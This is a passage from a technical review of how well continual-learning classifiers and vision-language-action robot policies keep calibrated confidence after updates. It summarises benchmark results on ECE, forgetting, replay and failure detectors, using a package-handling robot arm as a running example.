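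Neither approach can handle the first pouch if the network has no label for it. Even a conformal set containing box, mailer and bag would be wrong. KnowNo's "not listed here" option partly solves this by letting the robot ask a person about something its list of answers does not cover.

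## Benchmark experiments on calibration in continual learning

Image benchmarks are the fastest way to test whether continual learners stay calibrated, because a computer can run an updated classifier on 10,000 labelled test images in seconds, while a robot may need days of grip attempts to recalibrate one threshold. Most experiments with Bayesian learners have used these benchmarks to measure things other than calibration, such as accuracy or the detection of unfamiliar images, even where the researchers call the uncertainty reliable or calibrated.

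### Calibration without a Bayesian learner

In 2024, Li and colleagues published the first broad study of calibration in continual learning. They trained networks on four streams of data, each divided into tasks that arrive one after another:

- **Split MNIST** has handwritten digits, with two new digits in each of five tasks.
- **Split CIFAR-100** has small photographs of 100 kinds of object, with ten new kinds in each of ten tasks.
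- **EuroSAT** has satellite images, with two new types of land in each of five tasks.
- **Atari** has five video games in turn. The network sees four consecutive frames and predicts which action a trained game-playing program chose.

The first three streams are class-incremental. In the Atari stream, the games change but the possible actions stay the same. The networks never received the task's identity at test time.

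The researchers compared three training strategies with training on all the data together. Plain fine-tuning uses only the new data. Experience replay adds examples from a store of 2,000 or 4,000, depending on the stream. DER++ also stores the network's original outputs for those examples and penalises later outputs that drift from the originals. The table gives accuracy and then ECE at the end of training, before any correction, averaged over three random seeds.

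| Training strategy | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 | EuroSAT | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data together | 93.0% / 4.5% | 64.4% / 14.6% | 91.5% / 4.5% | 55.1% / 2.2% |
| DER++ | 92.7% / 2.0% | 35.2% / 36.5% | 77.4% / 11.3% | 32.4% / 12.5% |
| Replay | 91.0% / 3.8% | 40.4% / 38.4% | 80.6% / 11.1% | 29.3% / 48.9% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 19.9% / 70.3% | 7.9% / 72.4% | 19.8% / 76.6% | 20.6% / 34.6% |

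With plain fine-tuning, accuracy fell to 7.9% but confidence stayed high, giving an ECE of 72.4 points. ECE does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, but one that is right only 7.9% of the time can be underconfident by only a few points on average. Nearly all of the error must therefore be overconfidence, and the network's average confidence was probably close to 80%. A package-handling arm in this state would often act without asking and drop most of what it lifted.

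Replay restored much of the lost accuracy, but its ECE on Split CIFAR-100 was still more than two and a half times that of joint training. On Atari, replay was more accurate than fine-tuning but worse calibrated. This is probably because the network trained repeatedly on the same stored examples until it memorised them, which would raise its confidence on all similar inputs. DER++ may have avoided this because it trains the network to reproduce its earlier, less extreme outputs as well as the correct labels.

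Continual learning did not always harm calibration. On Split MNIST, DER++ had a lower ECE than joint training. However, the digits are so easy to classify that good calibration on them is only weak evidence of good calibration on harder images.

### Replayed Calibration

Li and colleagues then tested five ways to improve these figures. Entropy regularisation rewards the network during training for spreading its probability over several classes. It changed the continual learners' ECE by at most slightly more than three points. Temperature, vector and matrix scaling correct the outputs after training, using held-out examples. The fifth method, Replayed Calibration, changes which examples the scaling methods use.

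After an update, a continual learner normally has held-out examples only from the newest task. A correction fitted to those examples can worsen calibration on older tasks. On Split CIFAR-100, vector scaling fitted this way raised the replay network's ECE from 38.4% to 50.1%.

1. Set aside part of each new task's data (10% or 20% in these experiments) and train on the rest.
2. Combine the examples just set aside with a small store of examples set aside from earlier tasks. The network has trained on none of them.
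3. Fit the temperature, vector or matrix correction to this mixture by minimising the negative log-likelihood.
4. Leave the correction in place as part of the network, add some of the newest set-aside examples to the store, and go on to the next task.

The published results for Split CIFAR-100 allow 36 comparisons between a correction with the store and the same correction without it. The store lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in 34 of them.

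| Strategy and correction | ECE, newest task only | ECE, with stored examples | Accuracy, newest task only | Accuracy, with stored examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER++, temperature | 28.4% | 27.5% | 32.8% | 41.8% |
| DER++, vector | 34.6% | 9.6% | 23.3% | 34.3% |
| DER++, matrix | 37.3% | 8.5% | 19.0% | 37.3% |
| Replay, temperature | 23.7% | 14.6% | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Replay, vector | 50.1% | 26.0% | 35.0% | 46.8% |
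| Replay, matrix | 49.8% | 27.1% | 34.7% | 46.4% |

The best ECE, 8.5%, was lower than that of uncorrected joint training, but joint training with vector scaling reached an ECE of 5.8% at 68% accuracy.

Vector and matrix scaling probably gained so much from the old examples because a class-incremental network tends to favour the newest classes. When fitted on examples from every class, both methods can lower the scores of the newest classes. Temperature scaling cannot do this because it divides all the scores by the same number. Matrix scaling is risky, though. When Li and colleagues varied the learning rate for fitting it after joint training, the ECE ranged from about 10% to 60%.

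Some corrections greatly reduced accuracy. The uncorrected replay network was right on 40.4% of the photographs, but its accuracy fell to 23.2% with temperature scaling and 15.3% with Replayed Calibration. Three runs are too few to estimate the second figure precisely, as its standard deviation was 8.6 points. Any drop is surprising, since temperature scaling never changes the predicted class. The drop probably comes from the fourth step, where the network trained on each new task with the temperature still in place, so the temperature affected what it learned. Engineers could avoid this by applying the temperature only to the confidence the robot reports. Li and colleagues kept the corrections because, in a side experiment with matrix scaling, removing them before each new task made the network forget everything it had learned.

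In other settings, the correction raised accuracy. Matrix scaling with stored examples raised the accuracy of plain fine-tuning on Split MNIST from 19.9% to 37.8%, which means that the correction was itself learning to recognise old digits. On the satellite images, vector scaling with stored examples raised replay's accuracy from 80.6% to 85.0% and reduced its ECE from 11.1% to 4.7%, close to the 4.5% of uncorrected joint training.

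The study is good evidence that preventing forgetting does not by itself produce calibrated confidence. None of the three strategies was Bayesian, so the study cannot show whether a posterior over the weights would have helped.

### Corrections that depend on the task

Later research has dealt with two weaknesses of Replayed Calibration: it fits one correction for all tasks, and it needs held-out examples of old tasks.

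Serra and Buettner measured average confidence on each task at the end of training and found it much higher on the newest task than on the others. The ideal temperature was lowest for the newest tasks and varied among the old ones, so a single temperature could make some tasks worse while improving the average. Their method, DATS, estimates how far an image is from the newest task and sets the temperature accordingly:

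T = w × d + T_base.

Here d is the distance, from 0 for the newest classes to 1 for the most different ones, and w and T_base are fitted to stored examples by minimising the Brier score. The method finds d by averaging the network's internal features for each class and comparing the averages. Suppose T_base is 1.1 and w is 0.9. If the arm's scores for "pouch" and "bag" are 4 and 1, its confidence in "pouch" is 94% when pouches are the newest product (d = 0) and 82% when they are an old product that differs most from the newest (d = 1).

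In tests on standard and medical images, DATS consistently reduced the error on the worst-affected task, where earlier methods sometimes increased it. But it calculates one distance for each batch of test images, using the classes that at least 60% of the images most resemble. That suits a benchmark that tests one task at a time, but if a conveyor carried boxes, pouches and tubes in random order, a batch would get one temperature for all three.

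Holding out stored examples for calibration also lowers accuracy. When Hwang, Kim and Whang (2025) reserved a quarter of the replay memory for calibration in *T-CIL*, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 53.6%, compared with 56.3% when the network could train on the whole memory. Calibrating on examples the network has already trained on does not work either. The network classified almost 100% of them correctly, so the best temperature for them was far too low and pushed confidence towards 100%.

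T-CIL makes the memorised examples difficult again. It changes each stored image slightly in the direction that makes a chosen wrong class more likely:

changed image = image − ε × sign(slope of the loss for the wrong class).

For an old task, T-CIL pushes each image toward the wrong class that the network finds most similar, which makes an error easy to cause. For the newest task, it pushes each image toward the least similar class. It uses held-out examples of the newest task to choose a single size of change, ε, for all images, and then fits an ordinary temperature to the changed images. According to Hwang and colleagues, this gave better calibration than existing corrections on several image collections and left accuracy almost unchanged. The method relies on the network being less accurate on old tasks than on new ones. That is usual in these benchmarks, but a robot may well learn boxes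 from thousands of examples and later learn pouches from a few dozen, which could make it more accurate on the older task.

Researchers have also changed how they report calibration error. *SAMix* (2025) calculates ECE separately for each task and averages the results, so errors on different tasks cannot cancel out. It also reports an overconfidence error, which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and weights them by confidence. For language models, Shihab and colleagues recalculated separate thresholds for each task, following the same principle as Replayed Calibration. Their method needed less than 1% of the memory of ordinary replay.

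### A Bayesian learner with a measured ECE

Skatchkovsky, Jang and Simeone (2022) directly tested a Bayesian continual learner in *Bayesian continual learning via spiking neural networks*, published two years before the study by Li and colleagues. They used networks whose units communicate through brief pulses, as nerve cells do. Such networks can run on very low-power chips, which would suit a small robot. The researchers simulated one of these chips, including its 8-bit precision.

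Each weight had a mean and a precision, and the posterior after one task became the prior for the next. The learner also stored 7.5% of the old training examples and replayed them. It went through each Split MNIST task once, and the researchers averaged predictions over ten sampled networks. They compared the learner with a conventional network of the same type, trained with a method from Kirkpatrick and colleagues.

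| Learner | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 77.2% | 0.39 |
| Bayesian, same ten networks for every image | 85.4% | 0.36 |
| Bayesian, ten new networks for each image | 85.0% | 0.36 |

The Bayesian learner was better on both measures, but its ECE of 0.36 is very poor. The DER++ network of Li and colleagues had an ECE of 0.02 on the same digits. The networks and training differed too much for a fair comparison, but the DER++ result shows that a much lower ECE is possible on these digits.

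Most of this error must be underconfidence. A network that is right 85.4% of the time can be overconfident by at most 14.6 points, even if it is 100% confident in every answer, so at least 21 of the 36 points must come from underconfidence, and probably more. A robot with this network would ask for help far too often, which is inefficient but safer than asking too rarely. Skatchkovsky and colleagues describe Bayesian learning mainly as a cure for overconfidence, and the conventional networks were overconfident in their tests without continual learning, but on Split MNIST the main problem seems to have been underconfidence.

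The same researchers tracked ECE on every task during training, which few others have done. They used digits recorded with an event camera, which registers changes in brightness instead of whole frames. As new digits arrived, the Bayesian learner's ECE stayed more stable than the conventional network's and varied less between tasks.

These results modestly support the idea that Bayesian continual learners are better calibrated. The experiments trained small networks on digits, with three repetitions, and used replay as well as a prior. The training objective also scales the prior's influence by an adjustable factor. In a separate test, a small factor led to overconfidence away from the training data and a large one led to inaccurate predictions, so the uncertainty depended on tuning as well as on Bayes' rule.

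### BAdam's accuracy tests

Foster and Brintrup tested BAdam, the prior-based method that borrows its step sizes from Adam, without replay. On class-incremental Split MNIST, it reached 41% accuracy after 20 passes over each task. Elastic weight consolidation, VCL, BGD and two other prior-based methods all scored 20% or 21%, about the same as plain fine-tuning. On Split FashionMNIST, which has pictures of clothing, BAdam reached 31%, while the next best method reached 23%. Its advantage was specific to class-incremental problems. When each task scrambled the pixels of the digits in a new way, BAdam scored 81%, below the 85% scored by memory aware synapses, another prior-based method.

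Their second experiment was closer to a robot's situation. Each task became more common, peaked and faded into the next, so examples of both were mixed for a while. The network saw each example once, without being told which task it came from. BAdam again reached 41% on the digits, ahead of 27% for a method designed to work without task labels. On clothing it reached 25%, compared with 23% for VCL, but results varied so much between runs that the gap could be chance.

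Foster and Brintrup promise "calibrated uncertainty that is important for safe real-world deployment" in their abstract, but even the third version of their paper contains no ECE, Brier score, likelihood score or reliability diagram. If BAdam were calibrated, its average confidence would match its 41% accuracy, but that can't be checked from accuracy alone. On the same digits, for example, Li and colleagues' fine-tuned network had an average confidence near 90% with an accuracy of 20%.

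Measuring calibration would take little work. The network already computes a probability for every digit to choose one, so the researchers would only have to save the highest probability for each test image and compare it with whether the chosen digit was correct.

### Unfamiliar images after hundreds of tasks

Bonnet and colleagues tested the uncertainty of MESU, the method with a limited memory window, but as a detector. In their longest experiment, a small network learned 200 tasks in a row, each with the pixels of handwritten digits scrambled in a different way. MESU then averaged 91.3% on the five most recent tasks. Elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence, which both need to know when tasks change, reached 88.5% and 87.0%. A Bayesian method equivalent to MESU without the window could no longer learn new tasks properly and stayed around 70%.

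The researchers next compared uncertainty on digits with uncertainty on pictures of clothing. MESU separated the two well. The Bayesian method without a window did worst, below even the networks with no distribution over their weights. In the 1,000-pass experiment where its weight variances collapsed, it also lost the ability to detect unfamiliar images, while MESU's AUROC stayed close to 1. A posterior therefore does not guarantee useful uncertainty if it keeps narrowing.

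A more realistic test used photographs. The network learned to recognise five families of animals, and each new task showed a different species from every family. After three tasks, MESU still classified 93% of the photographs from the first task correctly, compared with 72% for ordinary training. Its epistemic uncertainty also distinguished whales, which belonged to none of the families, from the animals it knew. The conventional network failed to do this, but the researchers scored it by the spread of its output probabilities, because a network with a single value for each weight has no epistemic uncertainty to measure. Some of MESU's advantage in detecting whales could therefore come from the different score, and an ensemble of conventional networks would have been a fairer comparison.

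These tests show that MESU can rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones, but they do not show that its confidence matches its accuracy. Bonnet and colleagues called MESU's uncertainty estimates "reliable" in the abstract of an earlier preprint, but in the published abstract they claim only that the estimates support robust detection, which fits the evidence better.

### Networks with binary weights

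Cottart, Ballet and colleagues (2026), in *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, adapted the memory window to networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. Such networks replace multiplication with much simpler operations, so sampling ten of them is affordable even on a small processor. Their method, BiMU, keeps one number λ for each weight, and

P(weight = +1) = 1/(1 + e^(−2λ)).

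At λ = 0 both values are equally likely. As evidence accumulates, λ moves away from zero, and at λ = 3 the weight is +1 in 99.75% of the sampled networks. If most weights reach this state, the samples are almost identical and their disagreement disappears. This is the binary version of a shrinking variance. BiMU counters it with the update

λ_new = λ − η [slope of the loss + (λ − λ_prior)/(N cosh² λ)],

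where N is the length of the memory window. The second term in the brackets pulls λ back towards its prior. With a prior at zero, that term is 0.39/N at λ = 0.5 but only 0.03/N at λ = 3. The pull therefore works mainly by keeping weights from becoming nearly certain, and does little for those that already are.

The step size η depends on whether new evidence agrees with the weight's current sign. For a weight at λ = 3, with a slope of size 1 and a maximum step size of 1, η is 0.98 if the evidence agrees and 0.20 if it disagrees. One odd image therefore hardly affects a settled weight, but correcting one that has become wrong also takes more evidence.

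Cottart and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 scrambled-digit tasks, showing each image once. The table gives accuracy on the last five tasks and the AUROC for telling digits from clothing.

| Method | Weights | Accuracy | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiMU | binary | 90.3% | 0.99 |
| BayesBiNN (Bayesian, no memory window) | binary | 41.1% | 0.57 |
| MESU | real numbers | 91.7% | 0.95 |
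| Elastic weight consolidation, online version | real numbers | 81.8% | 0.66 |
| Ordinary training | real numbers | 66.6% | 0.87 |

Never forgetting again harmed a Bayesian learner, BayesBiNN, whose detection was little better than guessing. Ordinary training, which has no posterior and does not protect old tasks, produced a far better detector than either BayesBiNN or elastic weight consolidation.

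The researchers also used OpenLORIS-Object, a robot vision benchmark whose 12 tasks vary in lighting, clutter, image corruption and how much of an object is hidden. A fixed, pretrained network extracted features from each image, and only a final layer learned. Cottart and colleagues removed toys from the training data and checked whether the network could recognise them as unfamiliar.

With 1,024 features per image, BiMU's epistemic uncertainty had a perfect AUROC of 1.00, while ordinary training did no better than chance. With 8,192 features, both methods scored 1.00. With all 25,088 features, BiMU's AUROC fell to 0.90 even though its accuracy rose slightly, to 90.6%, so a team that checked only accuracy would have judged the largest version to be the best.

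### Using uncertainty to choose what to learn

BiMU can also use its uncertainty to decide which images to learn from. It runs each new image through ten sampled networks and calculates

disagreement = 1 − (number of networks that chose the most popular label)/10.

If seven networks predict "pouch" and three predict "bag", the disagreement is 0.3. If the disagreement reaches a fixed threshold, the system requests the correct label and trains on the image. Otherwise it skips the image.

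On a version of the robot-vision benchmark with some objects made rare, BiMU selected 3.1% of the images for labeling and reached 88.7% accuracy, compared with 87.8% when training on every image. Skipping images did no harm because most showed common objects that the network had already learned, and the gain came mainly from the rare objects. In a stream of animal photographs with no change of conditions, BiMU needed labels for 11% of the images to reach 84.5%. Its accuracy on rare animals was 41 percentage points higher than with the same number of randomly chosen images.

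The package arm could use this to decide which photographs to send to a person. Cottart and colleagues write that the method works while "retaining calibrated uncertainty", but they measured detection and the number of labels saved, not calibration. To choose images, the arm only needs the disagreement to be higher where a label would help, and engineers can adjust the threshold to suit the number of questions people have time to answer.

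The method also has the same weakness as Robin's training system. If all ten networks choose the same wrong label, the disagreement is zero and nobody corrects the error. Cottart and colleagues acknowledge a related case, in which the images stay familiar but the correct answers change. If a warehouse decided to group soft pouches with bags, the photographs would look the same and would not trigger a request for help.

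A learner can also use uncertainty to infer which task it is facing. Posterior meta-replay, a 2021 method from Henning, Cervera and colleagues, uses a second network to generate a separate posterior for each task. When the task is unknown, the learner can use the posterior that is least uncertain about the current image. The separate posteriors showed almost no forgetting, and performance was limited mainly by how well the learner recognised the right task. This choice again depends on comparing confidence, here across posteriors. If the posterior for bags is 97% confident about a pouch and the posterior for pouches is 90% confident, the learner picks the wrong one, even if the 90% is perfectly calibrated.

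### From image benchmarks to robots

The main advantage of these benchmarks is precision. With 10,000 test images, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so researchers can detect even a small gap between confidence and accuracy after a single update. A household robot would take much longer to collect as many outcomes.

Accurate calibration measurements depend partly on clean labels. Suppose a network is right 95% of the time at 95% confidence, but a warehouse's records list 4% of successes as failures and 4% of failures as successes. The measured success rate is then 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.04, or 91.4%, so a perfectly calibrated network appears overconfident by 3.6 points. If engineers fit a temperature to these records, they will make the network's confidence less accurate.

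The order of the tasks is artificial too, and it can determine which method performs best. Bonnet and colleagues trained a network on 11 sets of photographs, first one complete set after another, then with each set split into 16 parts and interleaved with the others. Elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence did well in the first arrangement and much worse in the second, while ordinary training improved. MESU did better than ordinary training in both. A warehouse is probably more like the second arrangement, because boxes keep arriving after the arm has learned to handle pouches. Split MNIST may be harder than real work in that respect, but it is easier in others because its images are centred, evenly divided among the classes and never near-copies of the previous frame.

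For these reasons, a poor result on a benchmark is more informative than a good one. If a learner's confidence is off by 38 points on tidy photographs with correct labels, there is little reason to trust it in a warehouse. An error of only 2 points shows that the learner is well calibrated on easy data, but its makers still have to measure its calibration on the robot's own camera images.

Even then, the experiments would measure confidence in a label. The Atari stream comes closest to testing confidence in an action, but it counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the game-playing program's move, even though another move might have scored just as well and the matching move might have lost the game. The networks never played, so their calibration error on Atari describes how closely their confidence matched their accuracy in predicting another player's choices. A robot's supervisor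 needs to know how often the robot's own choices will work.

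## Experiments with robot control policies

A vision-language-action (VLA) model predicts movements, so researchers can compare its confidence with whether the movements the robot chose worked. They have measured calibration in VLA models that stay fixed and forgetting in those that keep learning. The two measurements almost always come from separate experiments, mostly on different kinds of model.

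### From action probabilities to a confidence value

OpenVLA, a widely used open model, produces movements much as a language model produces text. At each step it processes a camera image and an instruction and outputs seven tokens: three for how far the gripper moves, three for how it turns, and one for opening or closing it. The model divides each of these seven dimensions into 256 ranges and assigns each range a probability. The robot makes the movement that corresponds to the most probable range in each dimension.

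Zollo and Zemel take the highest probability in each dimension and average the seven. Suppose these probabilities are 95%, 90%, 85%, 60%, 80%, 91% and 99%. The average is 86%, the lowest is 60%, and their product, the probability of the whole movement, is 31%. None of these numbers directly estimates the robot's chance of finishing the job, but Zollo and Zemel argue that the numbers may still be informative, because a policy tends to give its movements higher probabilities in familiar situations, where it also succeeds more often.

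Across the tests, the average gave an ECE of 13.7% and the lowest value gave 27.0%, but the best choice depended on the model. The lowest value worked best for MolmoAct. The highest value worked best for UniVLA, probably because it was close to 100% on nearly every attempt. When confidence is always 100%, ECE equals the failure rate, which was only about 4% for UniVLA.

Other VLA models, including π0 and π0.5, generate continuous movements by gradually refining random noise. They have no token probabilities to average, so this method does not apply to them.

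### Success rates and calibration error

Zollo and Zemel tested four models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. They used four suites of ten tasks each, of which LIBERO-10 has the longest tasks. Each task had 50 starting arrangements, which gives 500 attempts per suite. Every model had been fine-tuned on a suite before being tested on it. The table gives the success rate, followed by the ECE of the model's confidence before the first movement.

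| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 82.8% / 8.8% | 88.0% / 6.0% | 75.8% / 15.1% | 53.2% / 38.1% |
| MolmoAct | 86.0% / 11.3% | 93.6% / 4.6% | 84.6% / 12.9% | 77.2% / 17.5% |
| UniVLA | 97.2% / 16.2% | 96.2% / 8.2% | 95.8% / 11.6% | 93.2% / 13.4% |
| NORA | 89.4% / 9.9% | 96.0% / 21.0% | 88.0% / 6.5% | 67.4% / 18.4% |

The researchers sorted the attempts into 12 bins of about 42 each. In a test of this size, even a perfectly calibrated robot would have an ECE of about 4% under the plain binned formula, so the lowest figures in the table show little miscalibration, if any.

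For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, calibration error was generally lower where the success rate was higher. UniVLA and NORA showed no clear pattern. Zollo and Zemel suggest the models differ because OpenVLA and MolmoAct learn probabilities for each dimension of a movement directly, whereas the other two use tokens that are compressed codes for whole movements or sequences of movements.

The direction of the error also differed. NORA completed 96% of the Object tasks, so overconfidence can explain at most 4 points of its 21-point error, and the rest must be underconfidence. OpenVLA completed about half of the LIBERO-10 tasks. Its 38-point error there is almost certainly overconfidence, since underconfidence would require an average confidence of about 15%. Its average confidence was probably around 90%.

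The study also tested OpenVLA compressed to 8 and 4 bits per weight on three of the suites, bringing the total to 22 combinations of model and suite. Compression makes a model easier to run on a robot's own processor, and it changed the ECE by about 3 points at most.

The Brier scores are less encouraging. If a robot always reports its true success rate p, its Brier score is p(1 − p). For OpenVLA on the Spatial suite, that would be 0.142, slightly better than the 0.150 it scored. Always reporting the success rate would have scored better in all 22 combinations. The confidence values reported before the first movement were therefore less useful than a single success rate that engineers could estimate from earlier attempts. Recalibration might reveal useful differences between attempts, but only if the original values rank easy and hard attempts correctly.

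### Confidence during an attempt

The confidence values became more useful once the robot started moving. Zollo and Zemel tracked OpenVLA and its 8-bit version through three task suites. Calibration improved sharply until about halfway through an attempt, then levelled off or got worse. The difference in confidence between successful and failed attempts also tended to be largest around the halfway point. UniVLA showed a similar pattern.

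The late decline shows a limit of action probabilities. If the arm has already knocked over a bottle, the chance of success may be zero, but the model can still assign a high probability to its next movement. Averaging confidence over all the steps so far helped separate failures from successes, but made the ECE worse. Failed attempts got lower values than successful ones, but attempts with these lower values almost never succeeded, so the values were still far too high.

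The researchers illustrated how confidence could be used to stop a robot that puts a wine bottle on a rack. The rule would stop the arm if the robot's confidence was in the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and the arm was touching an object or within a few inches of one. In one attempt, confidence fell before the arm reached the bottle and stayed low, and the arm later knocked the bottle down. In another, confidence started below the threshold but recovered, and the attempt succeeded. The rule would also have stopped at least one successful attempt during the grasp. These examples were selected. To apply the rule, a working robot would have to estimate how far the task had progressed.

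### Prompt ensembles and action-wise Platt scaling

A VLA model's confidence can change when someone words the same instruction differently. Zollo and Zemel used a language model to write 20 versions of each instruction and averaged the VLA model's confidence across them. The robot still moved according to the original wording.

| Model and suite | ECE, original instruction | ECE, average of 20 versions |
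|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| OpenVLA, Object | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 15.1% | 11.6% |
| NORA, Spatial | 9.9% | 9.2% |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 16.2% | 15.7% |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 11.3% | 11.4% |

The method clearly helped OpenVLA and made little difference to the others. OpenVLA's Brier score on the Spatial suite fell only from 0.150 to 0.145. Better calibration alone would account for that drop, so the ensemble probably did not make it easier to tell failures from successes. The method needs no labelled attempts, which would suit a robot that has just been updated, but it needs 20 extra passes through a large model.

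Action-wise Platt scaling does use labelled attempts. Ordinary Platt scaling fits one correction to the averaged confidence. Zollo and Zemel found that ECE differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions of movement, so they fitted a separate correction to each dimension and then averaged:

corrected confidence = (1/7) Σ σ(α_d p_d + β_d).

Here p_d is the highest probability in dimension d, σ is the function that converts a score into a probability, and α_d and β_d are the two numbers to fit. The correction leaves the movements unchanged. It was fitted on 100 attempts and tested on the other 400, and this was repeated for 1,000 random splits. For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, it consistently gave a lower ECE than a single correction, in some cases by almost 20%.

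Both sets of attempts came from the same tasks and the same version of the policy, so the result does not show whether the correction would still work after a policy update.

The study is the most direct evidence on VLA calibration, but it tested only token-based models in one simulated benchmark, on tasks that resembled their training data. The models did not learn during the tests. Zollo and Zemel explain that an equivalent study on physical robots would take thousands of attempts. At 50 attempts a day, one robot would need 220 days to complete the 11,000 attempts used to test the 22 combinations.

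### Whether action probabilities can predict failure

Better calibration helps little if confidence is unrelated to the outcome of individual attempts. In *CalVLA*, OpenVLA's original action probabilities had an AUROC of 0.45 for detecting failures on LIBERO-10, no better than guessing. Calibration could make those probabilities match the average success rate, but they would still be almost useless for predicting whether a particular attempt will succeed.

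CalVLA tries to fix this by training the policy on its own results. It pairs moments from successful and failed attempts at the same task, taken about the same fraction of the way through, and trains the policy so that its average top probability is at least 0.2 higher in the successful attempt. The AUROC of the same signal rose to 0.73. The average success rate across three training runs fell from 58% to 55%. This could be chance, but changing action probabilities can also change which action the robot takes.

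A simple linear detector that used the unchanged policy's internal features reached 0.64, and the test was too small to show that CalVLA was better. An advantage of the detector is that it doesn't change the robot's movements. The experiment is one of the few to compare a policy's confidence before and after an update, though it compares only how well the confidence ranks attempts.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues are more optimistic about the original probabilities. They treat the chance of final success as a value to learn, as in reinforcement learning. Temporal-difference methods adjust the estimate at each step towards the estimate at the next, and the final estimate towards the actual result. They found that action probabilities corrected this way were competitive with other approaches at predicting success. The correction is learned from outcomes, so a robot would probably have to relearn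 it after an update that changed those probabilities.

### What VLA models forget

Two 2026 studies of forgetting report results that seem to conflict. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained π0 and GR00T N1.5 on the LIBERO suites, one task at a time. When they replayed 1,000 stored moments per earlier task, about 20% of the data, average forgetting was close to zero. Three smaller policies without pretraining lost between 13 and 25 percentage points.

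Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, trained π0.5 on five single-arm and five two-arm physical tasks, including hanging up a cup, folding a T-shirt and packing a box. After plain fine-tuning on the single-arm tasks one after another, the robot's score for stacking bowls had fallen to 20 out of 100 and its score for hanging the cup had fallen to 0.

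The results agree when we compare equivalent measurements. The table shows the average drop in score on earlier tasks, in points out of 100. The simulation study counted only completed tasks, while the physical study also gave credit for partial progress.

| Training method | Simulated tasks | Physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 56–76 | 69–81 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 54–77 | not tested |
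| Replay, 20% setting | between a gain of 7 and a loss of 8 | gain of 1.5–1.9 |
| Replay, 2% setting | about 10–20 | gain of 0.3 |
| Replay, 0.2% setting | almost everything | 9 |

In both studies, models forgot severely when trained only on new data and very little with enough replay. Zhu and colleagues conclude that VLA models forget more on physical data than they had in simulated tests, but the physical and simulated ranges overlap when there is no replay, and the models, tasks and scoring all differ. Their other criticisms of simulated tests are stronger. LIBERO's tasks resemble each other, the models may have seen similar data in pretraining, and some tests scale the robot's movements using data from tasks it has not yet reached.

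With very little replay, the physical robot did better than the simulated one. The replay percentages mean different things in the two studies, because the simulated study kept that share of every task's data, while the physical study divided a fixed store among all earlier tasks. At the smallest setting, the simulated policy kept ten random moments per task and the physical one kept one demonstration. A demonstration covers a task from beginning to end, which may explain why one was enough to cut the loss on the single-arm tasks from 81 points to 9. The 4,000 physical demonstrations take up 35 GB, or about 9 MB each, so a robot could easily store a few for every task.

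The robot also retained old skills better when it rehearsed them more often. It lost 21 points when 5% of training batches came from old tasks, but nothing at 20%. At 50%, old skills improved further, but the robot learned new tasks less well. Alternating single-arm and two-arm tasks required raising the share to 30% and rehearsing the two-arm tasks twice as often.

The elastic weight consolidation results are discouraging for prior-based methods. The penalty reduced the loss from 70 points to 61 for π0 on the Object suite and gave no improvement for GR00T. However, elastic weight consolidation is only one prior-based method, and neither study tried a learner that keeps a full distribution over its weights.

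A lost skill may be easy to restore. When Liu, Kim and colleagues retrained π0 on a forgotten task with all its original data, it regained its best success rate in 6–11% of the original training steps. A small policy needed 33–187%. This suggests that π0 retains much of what it learned about a task even when it can no longer do it. Both studies measured performance but not confidence, so they cannot show whether confidence falls when a skill is lost or rises when it is restored.

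### Reinforcement fine-tuning and LifelongVLA

Reinforcement fine-tuning is another way to limit forgetting. In *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) have the policy generate eight sequences of movements for each situation. They score each sequence by how closely it matches a demonstration and whether the robot could execute it, then make the higher-scoring ones more likely. A penalty discourages the new policy from moving far from a reference policy. The penalty resembles a prior-based method, except that it limits changes in behaviour rather than in individual weights.

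NORA-Long was trained on six LIBERO tasks and then on four new ones, with ten demonstrations of each new task and five stored demonstrations of each old one. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement fine-tuning reduced forgetting from 25.2 to 3.1 points on the Goal suite and from 17.3 to 12.8 on the long tasks. On a physical arm with four tasks, it reduced forgetting from 18.3 to 6.1 points. Both methods used replay, so these results do not show that reinforcement fine-tuning can replace it.

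LifelongVLA, from He and colleagues, leaves the main model frozen and trains two small add-ons. One learns the new task quickly, while the other changes more slowly and learns only from replay and the previous policy version's outputs. A gate sets how much each add-on contributes in a given situation. The system stores the model's internal encoding of up to 50 moments per task, rather than images.

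After ten simulated tasks, LifelongVLA averaged 83.2% success, compared with 70.2% for ordinary replay and 89.6% for training on all the tasks together. A version with a single add-on reached 74.6%, so separating fast and slow learning seems to help. On a physical arm that learned five tasks, LifelongVLA succeeded more than 80% of the time on each.

Reinforcement fine-tuning makes high-scoring movements more probable, so it might raise the policy's confidence, measured as average top probability, whether or not the robot completes more tasks. LifelongVLA trains the policy to reproduce earlier outputs, much as DER++ does for image classifiers, but its outputs are continuous movements with no token probabilities. The published experiments measure success and forgetting, so the effect of these methods on calibration is unknown.

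### Failure detectors after an update

A separate detector can identify failures without relying on the policy's own confidence. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network on a vision-language-action model's internal features to recognise attempts that will fail. Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold so that the detector should flag no more than a chosen share of successful attempts.

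On simulated tasks that the detector had not seen in training, its average AUROC was 0.77–0.78, depending on the version. Methods based on token probabilities averaged 0.54–0.62. The detector adds less than a millisecond per decision. The researchers also tested it on a physical arm with 13 tasks. One version adds up its scores over time, so they can exceed 1 and are not probabilities of failure. In the main experiments, the researchers used fixed policies and did not test the detector after an update.

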